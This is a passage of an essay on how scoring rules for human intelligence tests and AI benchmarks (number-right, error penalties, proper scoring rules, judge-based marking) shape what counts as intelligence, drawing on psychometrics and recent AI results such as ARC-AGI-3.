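# What General Intelligence Measures Should Reward: Accuracy, Calibration or Persuasion

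## How a scoring rule decides who counts as intelligent

In an intelligence test, many people do the same tasks under the same conditions so that a tester can compare their mental ability. Psychologists have built such tests since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists now build similar ones, called benchmarks, for AI systems. Every test of either kind has a scoring rule, which turns a response into credit. The simplest rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A tester can also take points off for mistakes, give credit for an accurate statement of doubt, or leave the marking to a judge, whom a persuasive candidate may win over. The same three candidates can each come first under a different rule, so people who disagree about scoring are partly disagreeing about what intelligence is.

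### Tests and the general factor

The psychologist Lee Cronbach defined a test as any systematic way of comparing how people behave. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) extends this definition to artificial systems. Testers standardise their instructions and marking so that they can compare results. Comparison is also the source of the best-known idea in the field, the general factor, or g.

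The English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* in 1904. At one English preparatory school, he collected the boys' ranks in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and tested how well they could distinguish two tones by pitch. He then correlated each pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank people in the same order, and 0 means that a person's rank on one doesn't help predict their rank on the other. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Spearman attributed this to a "common fundamental Function" that every subject draws on to some degree.

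Later researchers have found the same pattern across many tests. To calculate g, an analyst expresses each score as a distance from that test's average, correlates every pair of tests, and finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variance among people as possible. Each test's weight is called its loading, and each person's weighted sum is their g score. Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, close to the average of 0.45 to 0.50 that Gignac and Szodorai give for human abilities. The weighted sum then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, of the variance. This is within the range of 40 to 60% that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives as typical of human test batteries.

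The number g describes differences between people, so nobody could find it by studying one person. It is also a statistical summary and need not be a cause. Some psychologists hold that g reflects a real property of the brain, such as processing speed. Others, as Krakauer explains, accept the correlations but deny that any single capacity produces them.

The pattern also appears among large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Krakauer treated models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.82. Among the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, one component captured 90% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75%, across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Krakauer's newest group, which has only four models, the share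 drops to 64% on a set of four benchmarks.

Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which by itself makes scores rise together, so these figures don't prove that the models have a general mind. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for model size. Scoring rules can also affect the general factor, because factor analysis starts from scores that have already been awarded. If every test in a battery rewards guessing, people who guess freely will score somewhat higher on all of them, and the general factor will partly reflect their willingness to guess. So researchers can't use g to decide which scoring rule is right.

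### Construct validity

Nobody observes intelligence directly. It is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. When no outside measure is good enough to settle this, the evidence has to come from a pattern of results. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The scores might reflect proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If they also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

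Other people's opinion used to be the measure of intelligence. Spearman counted "the general impression produced upon other people" as one of four kinds of intelligence, and had teachers rank their pupils by brightness. After he corrected for measurement error, the quality that makes teachers call a child clever had a correlation of 0.90 with general intelligence, slightly higher than the 0.86 for mathematics. But the impressions themselves were noisy, and he concluded that a child's rank in arithmetic class was in practice a more reliable sign of intelligence.

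Cronbach and Meehl recall that testers first valued the French psychologist Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its scores agreed with teachers' judgments, and would have thrown it out otherwise. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, testers questioned the teachers' judgment rather than the score. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of touch and later trusted over it. Answer keys had replaced human judges, and anyone who wants to bring the judges back has to explain why the replacement was a mistake or what it left out.

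Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence, for measurement purposes, as the maximal capacity to complete a new, standardised task "with veridical scoring", meaning scoring against widely agreed objective criteria. They hold that all valid intelligence tests use such scoring. Their definition rules out scoring by a judge who can be persuaded, but it doesn't specify whether a wrong answer should score lower than a blank.

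*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only if a response agrees with a stored answer. Under plain exact matching, "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer both earn zero. 13.0% of the benchmarks used human ratings at least in part. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

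Experts have not agreed on a definition of intelligence that could pick out the correct scoring rule. Gignac and Szodorai cite a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers six that might be used to compare people with machines, including IQ scores, learning efficiency and the ability to predict. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen holds that such definitions are not right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for their purpose. It seems sensible to treat scoring rules the same way. The alternative is to accept the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is "what the tests of intelligence test", which would let whoever writes the scoring rule decide by fiat what counts as intelligent.

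### Ability and disposition

Ability is what a test-taker can do at best, and disposition is what it tends to do. An engineer may be able to solve a hard equation but not bother when nothing is at stake. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, observe that psychologists usually treat intelligence as an ability and personality as a disposition, and measure intelligence with questions that have right answers and personality with rating scales.

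The data separate ability from motivation, though not completely. In Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart*, 138 people searched the internet for information, and their motivation rose significantly under conditions that called for maximum performance. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (2008) reports that tests of ability and tests of motivation fall on separate factors, which correlate at 0.44. Ability and motivation both predicted people's typical performance, but only ability predicted their best performance.

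A test that brings out everyone's best effort should come close to measuring ability, but many tests don't do this. Spearman had to run one session with the schoolmasters out of the room, and noticed that some boys were "very zealous while others were visibly indifferent". Kyllonen and Kell argue that psychologists mostly ignore how differences in effort affect scores, especially when the stakes are low.

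*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the distinction a mathematical form for AI systems. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a disposition, the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that the chance of success peaks inside a band and falls on both sides. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but both reckless and timid choosers miss it.

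One of the dispositions measured in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) is ultracrepidarianism, the readiness to answer when unsure rather than stay silent. The paper defines it as speaking without the necessary information, or answering as if expert when one is not. It reports that considering this tendency as well as abilities made a difference to predicting results on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the passage supplied. This is to be expected, since the right response to those questions is not to answer.

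The classification is less clear than it looks, because noticing that one does not know something is plausibly an ability, while admitting it is a disposition that depends on the penalty for doing so.

### Three candidates and three rules

Suppose that A, B and C take a test of 100 short-answer questions, and that a guess is right one time in four. A knows 60 answers and leaves the other 40 blank. B also knows 60 and guesses the rest. C knows only 40 and guesses the other 60, but is very persuasive. If a judge marks the answers after hearing the candidates defend them, the judge accepts 40 of C's wrong answers and 10 of B's.

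| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Questions left blank | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucky guesses | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong guesses | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong guesses the judge accepts | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| **Score for accuracy** | 60 | **70** | 55 |
| **Score with one point off per error** | **60** | 40 | 10 |
| **Score from the judge** | 60 | 80 | **95** |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a candidate answers correctly. "I don't know" counts as not correct, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. B scores ten points higher than A, who knows exactly as much, only because B guesses where A says "I don't know."

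If each error loses one point, a guess gains a point a quarter of the time and loses one otherwise, for an average loss of half a point. B therefore loses an average of 20 points on 40 guesses, and A wins. A and B still differ only in their willingness to guess, but the scoring rule now favors A. If an error loses L points, a guess breaks even when 0.25 = 0.75 × L, so L is one third. At that penalty, A and B both average 60 and C averages 40, which matches what each of them knows. This result depends on every guess having the same known chance of success, whereas real test-takers have hunches of varying strength. No penalty of any size puts C in front.

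Neither rule scores the candidates' confidence. Suppose that B attaches a confidence to every answer. If B claims certainty on all 100, the 30 wrong answers are confident errors, meaning that B presents them as known to be right. If B instead claims certainty on the 60 and 25% confidence on the rest, B is perfectly calibrated, because stated confidence matches the rate of success. B gets 70 right either way, but the difference is large for anyone who has to act on the answers. Testers can reward calibration with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true confidence gives the best expected score. A candidate can, however, be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers, for example by guessing all 100, claiming 25% confidence in each and getting 25 right.

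C wins by persuasion, which means changing what others believe or do by communicating with them, whether or not the message is true. To bluff is to pretend to have more strength or knowledge than one has in order to change what another person does. C is bluffing if C knows the answers are guesses and defends them as facts, but is mistaken and convincing if C believes them. B's guesses on a machine-marked answer sheet are not bluffs, because there is nobody to mislead.

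If the test is meant to measure what C knows about the subject, the judge made 40 mistakes and the score of 95 is plainly invalid. But the same score would correctly identify C for a tester who wanted the candidate best able to get people to listen and win them over. The best-known test of machine intelligence, Alan Turing's, also depends on whether a human judge is convinced.

Some people think a measure of general intelligence should reward correct answers, others favor knowing how far one's answers can be trusted, and others favor influence over other minds. A fourth view is that one score cannot do justice to all three. Defenders of these views disagree partly about values and partly about questions that evidence can help answer, such as whether benchmarks that count only correct answers encourage confident errors, and whether penalties for wrong answers measure knowledge or willingness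 to gamble. They also disagree about whether calibration is part of intelligence or a separate trait, whether bluffing well is a form of intelligence, whether persuasive people are more intelligent than others, and how often human judges reward the true answer.

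## The case for counting correct answers

Number-right scoring, the simplest rule, gives credit only for correct answers. Its defenders usually accept that a good mind involves more than being right, but they consider correct answers to hard and unfamiliar questions the best evidence of how much someone can do. They argue that giving credit for candour or eloquence only mixes other qualities into the score.

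### Best effort and the general factor

Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon scored children by counting correct answers. Their 1908 scale listed a few tasks for each age, such as repeating a string of digits, and a child passed or failed each one. The examiner found the highest age at which the child failed no more than one task, then added a year for every five tasks the child passed above that age. Silence and a foolish answer both counted as failures. Spearman's pitch test gave no credit for style either, since it scored only whether a boy picked the higher of two tones.

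Spearman later argued that the choice of questions hardly matters, because every mental test draws on g to some degree. The arithmetic supports this if g is the only thing the tests share. In the earlier example of ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5, each test correlates with the common factor at about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, because half the variation in its scores comes from things specific to that test, such as knowing French. Adding up all ten scores partly cancels out these specific influences, so the total correlates with the common factor at about 0.95.

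The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, described it as a distillate of what mental tests have in common, without the information, skills and strategies peculiar to each. He was among those who trace the correlations between tests to a real property of the brain. Vocabulary tests are consistently among those with the highest loadings on g, even though knowing what a word means seems to be a matter of memory. Jensen's explanation, which Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) discuss in *More Than "Just g"?*, was that learning over many years is itself a very complex task. If he was right, a correct answer to a plain factual question is evidence of ability as well as of schooling.

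Some evidence for a shared capacity comes from testing the same people repeatedly. Gignac and Szodorai describe an experiment in which 101 people took nine mental tests on 100 occasions over six months. The links between abilities were weaker within one person than between people, but when someone's working memory was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better too. This is modest support for Jensen, because the experiment covered only memory and speed. A defender of number-right scoring doesn't need stronger evidence, because a total score may be useful whether g is a cause or only a summary.

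Cronbach supplied the other half of the case by distinguishing maximum from typical performance, much as other psychologists separate ability from disposition. To measure maximum performance, a tester explains what earns credit and urges everyone to do their best. Typical performance can differ a good deal from this maximum. Gignac and Szodorai put the correlation between intelligence and people's usual appetite for intellectual activity at only about 0.45. If intelligence is maximum performance, then caution, boldness and honesty about one's doubts look like typical behaviour, which psychologists can measure separately.

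### What the scores predict

Test scores predict success at school. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* (Frey and Niileksela, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and educational attainment at 16, and an average correlation of 0.54 with school grades across 240 studies. Differences among the highest scorers matter too. *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* (Lubinski, 2025) describes 12-year-olds who do as well on college entrance exams as the average college-bound school leaver. They can complete a full high-school course in three weeks, and they later earn doctorates at ten times the usual rate. Those who score in the top 5% by the same standard earn them at twenty times the usual rate.

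The estimated correlation between general mental ability and job performance has fallen from 0.51 to 0.31 because the earlier figure was adjusted upward too much. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published that figure in 1998. Researchers make such adjustments because people who are hired usually differ less in ability than the people who applied, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. The adjustment estimates what the correlation would have been among all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that earlier analysts took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. They then applied it to every study, although about 80% had tested existing employees, for whom the right adjustment is usually small.

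*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then used only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22, or 0.16 before any correction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so ability accounted for 26% of the variance in job performance under the old estimate and about 5% under the newest.

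Researchers still dispute the size of the adjustment. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, also find that earlier estimates were too high. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reject the lower figures, partly because of how employers measure performance. In US Army data, ability correlated at 0.65 with soldiers' proficiency but only at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers. The gap is smaller in schools. According to *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status and Academic Achievement?*, g correlates at 0.61 to 0.77 with standardised tests but at about 0.44 with grades. These gaps probably arise partly because ratings and grades are poor measures of good work, and partly because tests are best at predicting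 other tests.

Lubinski quotes with approval a 2021 judgment that general mental ability "remains by far the best single predictor of important outcomes". For job performance, that no longer seems right. In the comparison by Sackett and colleagues, structured interviews predict performance best, at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40, while ability is at 0.31. This only partly supports keeping judges out of the scoring, because a structured interview still relies on a judge, although every candidate gets the same questions and the judge rates the replies against a fixed scale. Unstructured interviews, where a candidate's charm can affect the rating most, are at only 0.19.

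### New problems and ARC-AGI

A correct answer is evidence of intelligence only if the candidate had to work it out. This is why Gignac and Szodorai insist that the task be new. They describe two students who trained themselves to repeat strings of 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, when a typical adult manages seven. In another experiment, people who practised with digits didn't improve at remembering letters. The students had become experts at one task, so it would be a mistake to count their correct digits as intelligence. In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai thought most AI successes were this kind of expertise, because developers often train systems on the material in the tests.

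The AI researcher François Chollet had proposed a different remedy in 2019. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how well a system turns limited experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of many mental abilities, but Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI series, some of the most closely watched tests in AI. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid, getting every cell right for the answer to count.

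ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out how the foundation that runs the tests turns play into credit:

- The score for a completed level is (human actions / AI actions)², up to a ceiling of 1.15. The human figure is roughly the median among first-time players who finished the level. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 scores 0.25.
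- A level that the AI doesn't complete scores nothing.
- Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that misses only the last level can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. If it completes that level with twice the human number of actions, and matches the human on the rest, it gets 11.25/15, or 75%.
- The final score is the average over all games.

This is number-right scoring with a penalty for wasted moves. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. An inefficient solution still scores higher than giving up.

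The human comparison is less demanding than it sounds. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's study of 458 members of the public, reports that each game was beaten by at least two people, but only 2 of 14 players beat one of the published games. ARC Prize first compared AI systems with the second-best human on each level, then switched to the median because one lucky player could distort the standard. This change and a higher ceiling for each level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

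AI systems improved far more than that. When the test came out, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at a low effort setting and 62.7% at the highest, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Those scores come from the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only its own written notes. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning, and in one such run it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. Under Cronbach's distinction, 99.9% is the relevant figure if intelligence is maximal capacity. ARC Prize reports both set-ups, on the view that a generally intelligent system should manage without special help.

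AI systems can now solve most of the older grid puzzles too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. These results count against the 2024 verdict, since the tests use problems that the systems had not seen. But they don't quite meet Gignac and Szodorai's standard, which is that ideally a test-taker would not even know what type of question to expect, because developers can practise on the published games.

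### Correctness and the judge

One argument for counting correct answers is that they don't depend on who does the marking:

1. A score should depend on the candidate, not on the marker.
2. When experts settle the right answer beforehand, every marker gives a response the same credit.
3. When a judge decides after hearing the candidate, the credit varies with the judge and with the candidate's manner.
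4. So testers should count correct answers instead of asking a judge.

Practitioners make a similar argument. *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* (2025) warns that replacing standardised tests with looser methods increases subjectivity and the risk of error. The difference between structured and unstructured interviews supports this warning.

The obvious objection to counting correct answers is that the answer key can contain errors. If 5 answers in a key of 100 are wrong, a candidate who knows everything scores 95, while one who makes the same 5 mistakes and gets everything else right scores 100. Such errors matter most among the best candidates, whose ranking depends on a few points. But a fixed key has two advantages over a judge. Candidates can't persuade its author to favor their answers, because the author chooses the correct ones before meeting any candidate, and a tester who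 finds an error can correct it and rescore everyone.

Questions without a settled answer are a bigger problem. Experts may disagree about whether a legal argument is sound or a policy is wise, and a tester who requires wide agreement on the answers has to leave such questions out. The test then covers only the kinds of thinking that can be marked against an answer key.

The argument from impartial marking also proves less than its defenders want. It gives a reason not to reward persuasion, but it doesn't show that a blank should score the same as a wrong answer. A machine can deduct points for errors, or compare stated confidence with an answer key, as impartially as it can count correct answers.

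### Telling everyone to answer everything

Number-right scoring gives bold guessers an advantage, but its defenders have a simple remedy. The tester can explain that wrong answers lose no points and tell everyone to answer every question. If everyone complies, boldness no longer affects the results, and scores differ only because of knowledge and luck.

On the 100-question test that A, B and C took, someone who knows k answers and guesses the rest can expect a score of k + 0.25(100 − k), or 25 + 0.75k, which rises steadily with knowledge. A now expects 70, the same as B, while C still expects 55. The standard deviation on 40 guesses is about 2.7 points, so equally knowledgeable candidates will often finish a few points apart, but luck will hardly ever close a gap of 15. The tester doesn't need to correct for guessing, because when nobody leaves a blank, a fixed deduction for each error changes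 the scores but not their order.

People rarely guess blindly, which if anything strengthens the case for counting correct answers. Someone who can rule out two of four options knows more than someone who can rule out none, and will guess right more often. Telling candidates to answer every question lets this partial knowledge count, even for timid candidates who might otherwise leave the question blank.

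Not everyone follows the instruction to answer every question, though, and those who leave blanks are still at a disadvantage. The instruction also removes information. A's blanks had separated 60 known answers from 40 unknown ones, which would help anyone who had to rely on them. Once A fills in the blanks, the guesses look the same as the known answers. The instruction works if the only aim is to rank people by what they know, but it doesn't help a tester who also wants to find out whether people know the limits of their knowledge. The habit of always answering may also outlast the test, which is a particular worry for language models.

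### When wrong answers are cheap

The most ambitious argument is that a willingness to be wrong is a strength. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1,000, and making and checking an attempt costs $1. Any attempt with more than a 0.1% chance of success is then worth making. If each attempt has a 1% chance, 300 independent attempts cost $300 and have about a 95% chance of including a success. Someone who answers only when probably right will make none of these attempts and find nothing. So when checking is cheap and errors do no harm, a tester should reward people's correct answers and ignore their errors.

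The philosopher Karl Popper gave a similar account of science in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). A theory that rules out more possible observations is more likely to be false, but also easier to test and more valuable if it survives. Popper therefore wanted scientists to propose bold conjectures and then try hard to refute them.

Recent work in AI fits the pattern. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents separately write and test programs for each grid puzzle, and another component then checks and revises their solutions. It scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In a bolder case from theoretical computer science, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis, on which many results about the difficulty of other problems had relied, was that the work needed to solve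 a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. A system that answered only when it expected to be right would have had little reason to try. As Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a proof that a computer could check step by step, so nobody had to trust the system that produced it.

Most questions are harder to check. A patient may not learn for years whether a diagnosis was right, and a manager may never learn whether another plan would have worked better. If a right answer has a value of 1 and an undetected error has a value of −9, answering is better than not answering only for someone who is more than 90% likely to be right. Tests make this easy to overlook because the tester has the answer key and can easily check answers that would be very hard to check elsewhere. A high score under number-right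 rules therefore doesn't show that a candidate who answers even when unsure would be safe to rely on where nobody checks.

Popper also wanted scientists to treat bold ideas as conjectures and to look for their faults. A test that counts only correct answers leaves this out, because it gives people the same credit whether they present an answer as a guess or insist that it is a fact.

Even a flawless check of answers may not measure what people care about. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that the real goal is understanding and that a solved problem is only a proxy for it. The proxy worked well while people could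 hardly solve such a problem without coming to understand a great deal.

A defender can reply that correct answers often lead to understanding. Within days of the refutation in October, researchers had posted simpler proofs of the same result. Intelligence tests also always use answers as a proxy, since nobody needs the solution to a grid puzzle for its own sake. But a simple count of successes is an imperfect proxy, because it can't distinguish a player who has grasped the rules of a game from one who has tried every move. ARC Prize gives a similar reason for measuring the number of actions as well as whether a player finishes, so one of the best-known tests built on right answers no longer relies on counting them alone.

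## The case for rewarding knowledge of one's own limits

Critics of number-right scoring think a good mind also knows which of its answers to trust. They would deduct marks for errors, or ask candidates how confident they are and score their stated confidence. The reasoning behind both proposals appears in a nineteenth-century argument about religious belief.

### Two aims and a price

In 1877 the English mathematician William Clifford wrote that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The American psychologist and philosopher William James answered him in his 1896 essay "The Will to Believe". James pointed out that anyone who wants knowledge has two aims, "Believe truth! Shun error!", which can conflict. A person who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever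 rather than risk a wound. But he thought caution was usually right for scientists, who can wait for more evidence, whereas a court has to decide on the evidence it has.

A scoring rule sets a price between the two aims. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) makes this exact by giving a true belief a reward R and a false belief a penalty W, with neither for someone who suspends judgment. On a test where a right answer earns 1 and a blank earns 0, R is 1 and W is the error penalty, L. A candidate whose answer has a probability p of being right gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. The expected score from answering is therefore p − L(1 − p), which is better than the zero for a blank when

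p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75%, and 9 gives 90%. The penalty of one third in the earlier example gives 25%, which is why a guess with one chance in four broke even. Under number-right scoring, L and t are both zero.

Pettigrew also shows that if the reward R is larger than the penalty W, someone who believes both a statement and its opposite is certain to score above zero, because one of the two beliefs must be true and its reward outweighs the penalty for the other. Suppose a true-false test gives one point for a right answer, deducts half a point for a wrong one, and includes both "The heart has four chambers" and "The heart does not have four chambers". A candidate who marks both as true earns half a point for the pair. To discourage this, the tester needs a penalty above one point.

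### Making honesty pay

An error penalty reveals only whether a candidate's confidence is above or below the threshold for answering. With a penalty of 3, someone who is 76% sure and someone who is 99% sure both answer, and the tester can't tell them apart. Asking candidates to state their confidence would reveal more, but they need a reason to state it honestly.

The simplest scoring rule can reward overconfidence. Under this rule, a candidate who states a confidence of q earns q if the answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. Someone with a 70% chance of being right can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, by saying so, but 0.70 by claiming 100%. In general, someone with a probability p of being right can expect (1 − p) + q(2p − 1), which rises with q whenever p is above one half. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) warn in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice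 Items* that a linear rule like this one rewards people for claiming certainty about whatever they think most likely.

Weather forecasters had a similar problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. His remedy was to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the version now in common use, which is half of Brier's original for a yes-or-no event, a person who states q when the true probability is p has an expected score of

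p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on what the person says. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the rule is proper because the honest report gives the lowest expected score. Someone with a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only probabilities of zero and one without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Some of his colleagues disliked his scoring method at first, which he attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disappointment at how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

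The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is based on the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what turned out to be true. With base-2 logarithms, someone who gave the truth a probability of 50% loses 1 point, someone who gave it 25% loses 2, and someone who gave it 1% loses about 6.6. The worst Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a single confident error can outweigh any number of good answers. Testers therefore usually cap the loss. In the version Poizner and colleagues used, an answer scores 1 + log₁₀(x), where x is the probability given to the correct option. A probability of 100% scores 1, 50% scores 0.70, and 10% scores 0.

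The logarithmic score also measures how well a predictor can compress text. This follows from information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. If a predictor gives the next letter a probability of 1/2, a computer needs 1 bit to store that letter, and if the probability is 1/64, it needs 6 bits. The length of the compressed text is almost exactly the predictor's total logarithmic loss, so both ignorance and overconfidence make the file longer. Large language models learn to minimise this same loss in the first stage of their training, when they predict the next word or part of a word. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter thinks that compression is closely related to intelligence, and in 2006 he founded a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia.

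The logarithmic score has a natural unit, the bit of storage, so testers don't have to decide what a unit is worth. That doesn't make compression the right measure of intelligence, because every bit counts the same, and a predictor can save as much space by mastering a text's spelling and punctuation as by understanding its argument.

### Calibration and resolution

Proper scoring rules reward several qualities at once. Suppose three people each answer 200 questions and get 140 right, an accuracy of 70%. The first states 70% confidence in every answer. The second states 95% confidence in half the answers and 45% in the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. The third sorts the answers into the same two halves but states 100% and 70% confidence.

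| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% throughout | 95% and 45% | 100% and 70% |
| Share of answers right | 70% | 95% and 45% | 95% and 45% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.0325 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | 0.21 | **0.1475** | 0.18 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the success rate in each half. Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate in each half and the overall rate of 70%. The Brier score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) plus the calibration error minus the resolution.

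The first two people are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, but only the second has told the tester which answers to check. The third is overconfident about everything and still gets a better Brier score than the first. This seems right, because consistent overconfidence is easy to correct. Once a listener learns that the third person's "100%" means 95% and "70%" means 45%, that person's answers are as useful as the second's. No such adjustment can help with the first person, who can be perfectly calibrated by knowing only their overall success rate. Calibration alone is therefore a poor measure of intelligence.

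Brier found a pattern like the third person's in a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of at least 80%, it rained half the time, and when they gave it less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell wet days from dry ones to some extent, but he suggested that they adjust their scale. He also warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies is "not sufficient" to show how useful the forecasts are. A still weaker test compares only a person's average confidence with their overall success. Leclercq and Poumay (2004), in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, liken someone who passes it to a person who is always half an hour early or late and claims to be on time on average.

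Resolution matters for machines as well. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to estimate whether each answer from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, was right. The system showed an answer only if the estimate was above a set threshold. They compared it with a calibrated filter based on the model's own confidence. On a set of trivia questions, the new system answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the confidence filter, and its error rate on those answers was 14.5%, compared with 23.0%. Both systems chose from the same answers and both were calibrated, so the gain probably came mainly from better resolution.

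On a second set of questions, the same component scored worse than a system that always answers "I don't know". Its skill at spotting errors didn't carry over well, which is a problem for counting such skill as part of general intelligence. The skill may carry over somewhat better in people. Leclercq and Poumay report on tests in ten subjects taken by about 4,000 students entering Belgian universities. The students' tendency to overestimate or underestimate themselves in one subject had an average correlation of 0.43 with the same tendency in another.

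The Brier score has its own flaw when people rate their own answers, because a test-taker chooses the answer, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose whether it rains. A calibrated candidate whose answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worst when p is 50% and improves as p moves toward 0% or 100%. A candidate who is right 25% of the time and says so scores 0.1875, better than the first person in the table, who is right 70% of the time. Someone who writes nonsense for every answer and reports 0% confidence gets a perfect score of zero.

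So a test of ability also has to reward being right. One way to do this is to subtract the Brier score from accuracy. A calibrated candidate with confidence p then averages p − p(1 − p), or p², per answer. The first person averages 0.49, the calibrated guesser 0.0625, and the writer of nonsense 0. This rule is still proper, because accuracy doesn't depend on the stated confidence. On a multiple-choice test, the tester can instead ask for a probability for every option, so that someone who knows nothing has no safe wrong answer to choose.

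### Partial knowledge in examinations

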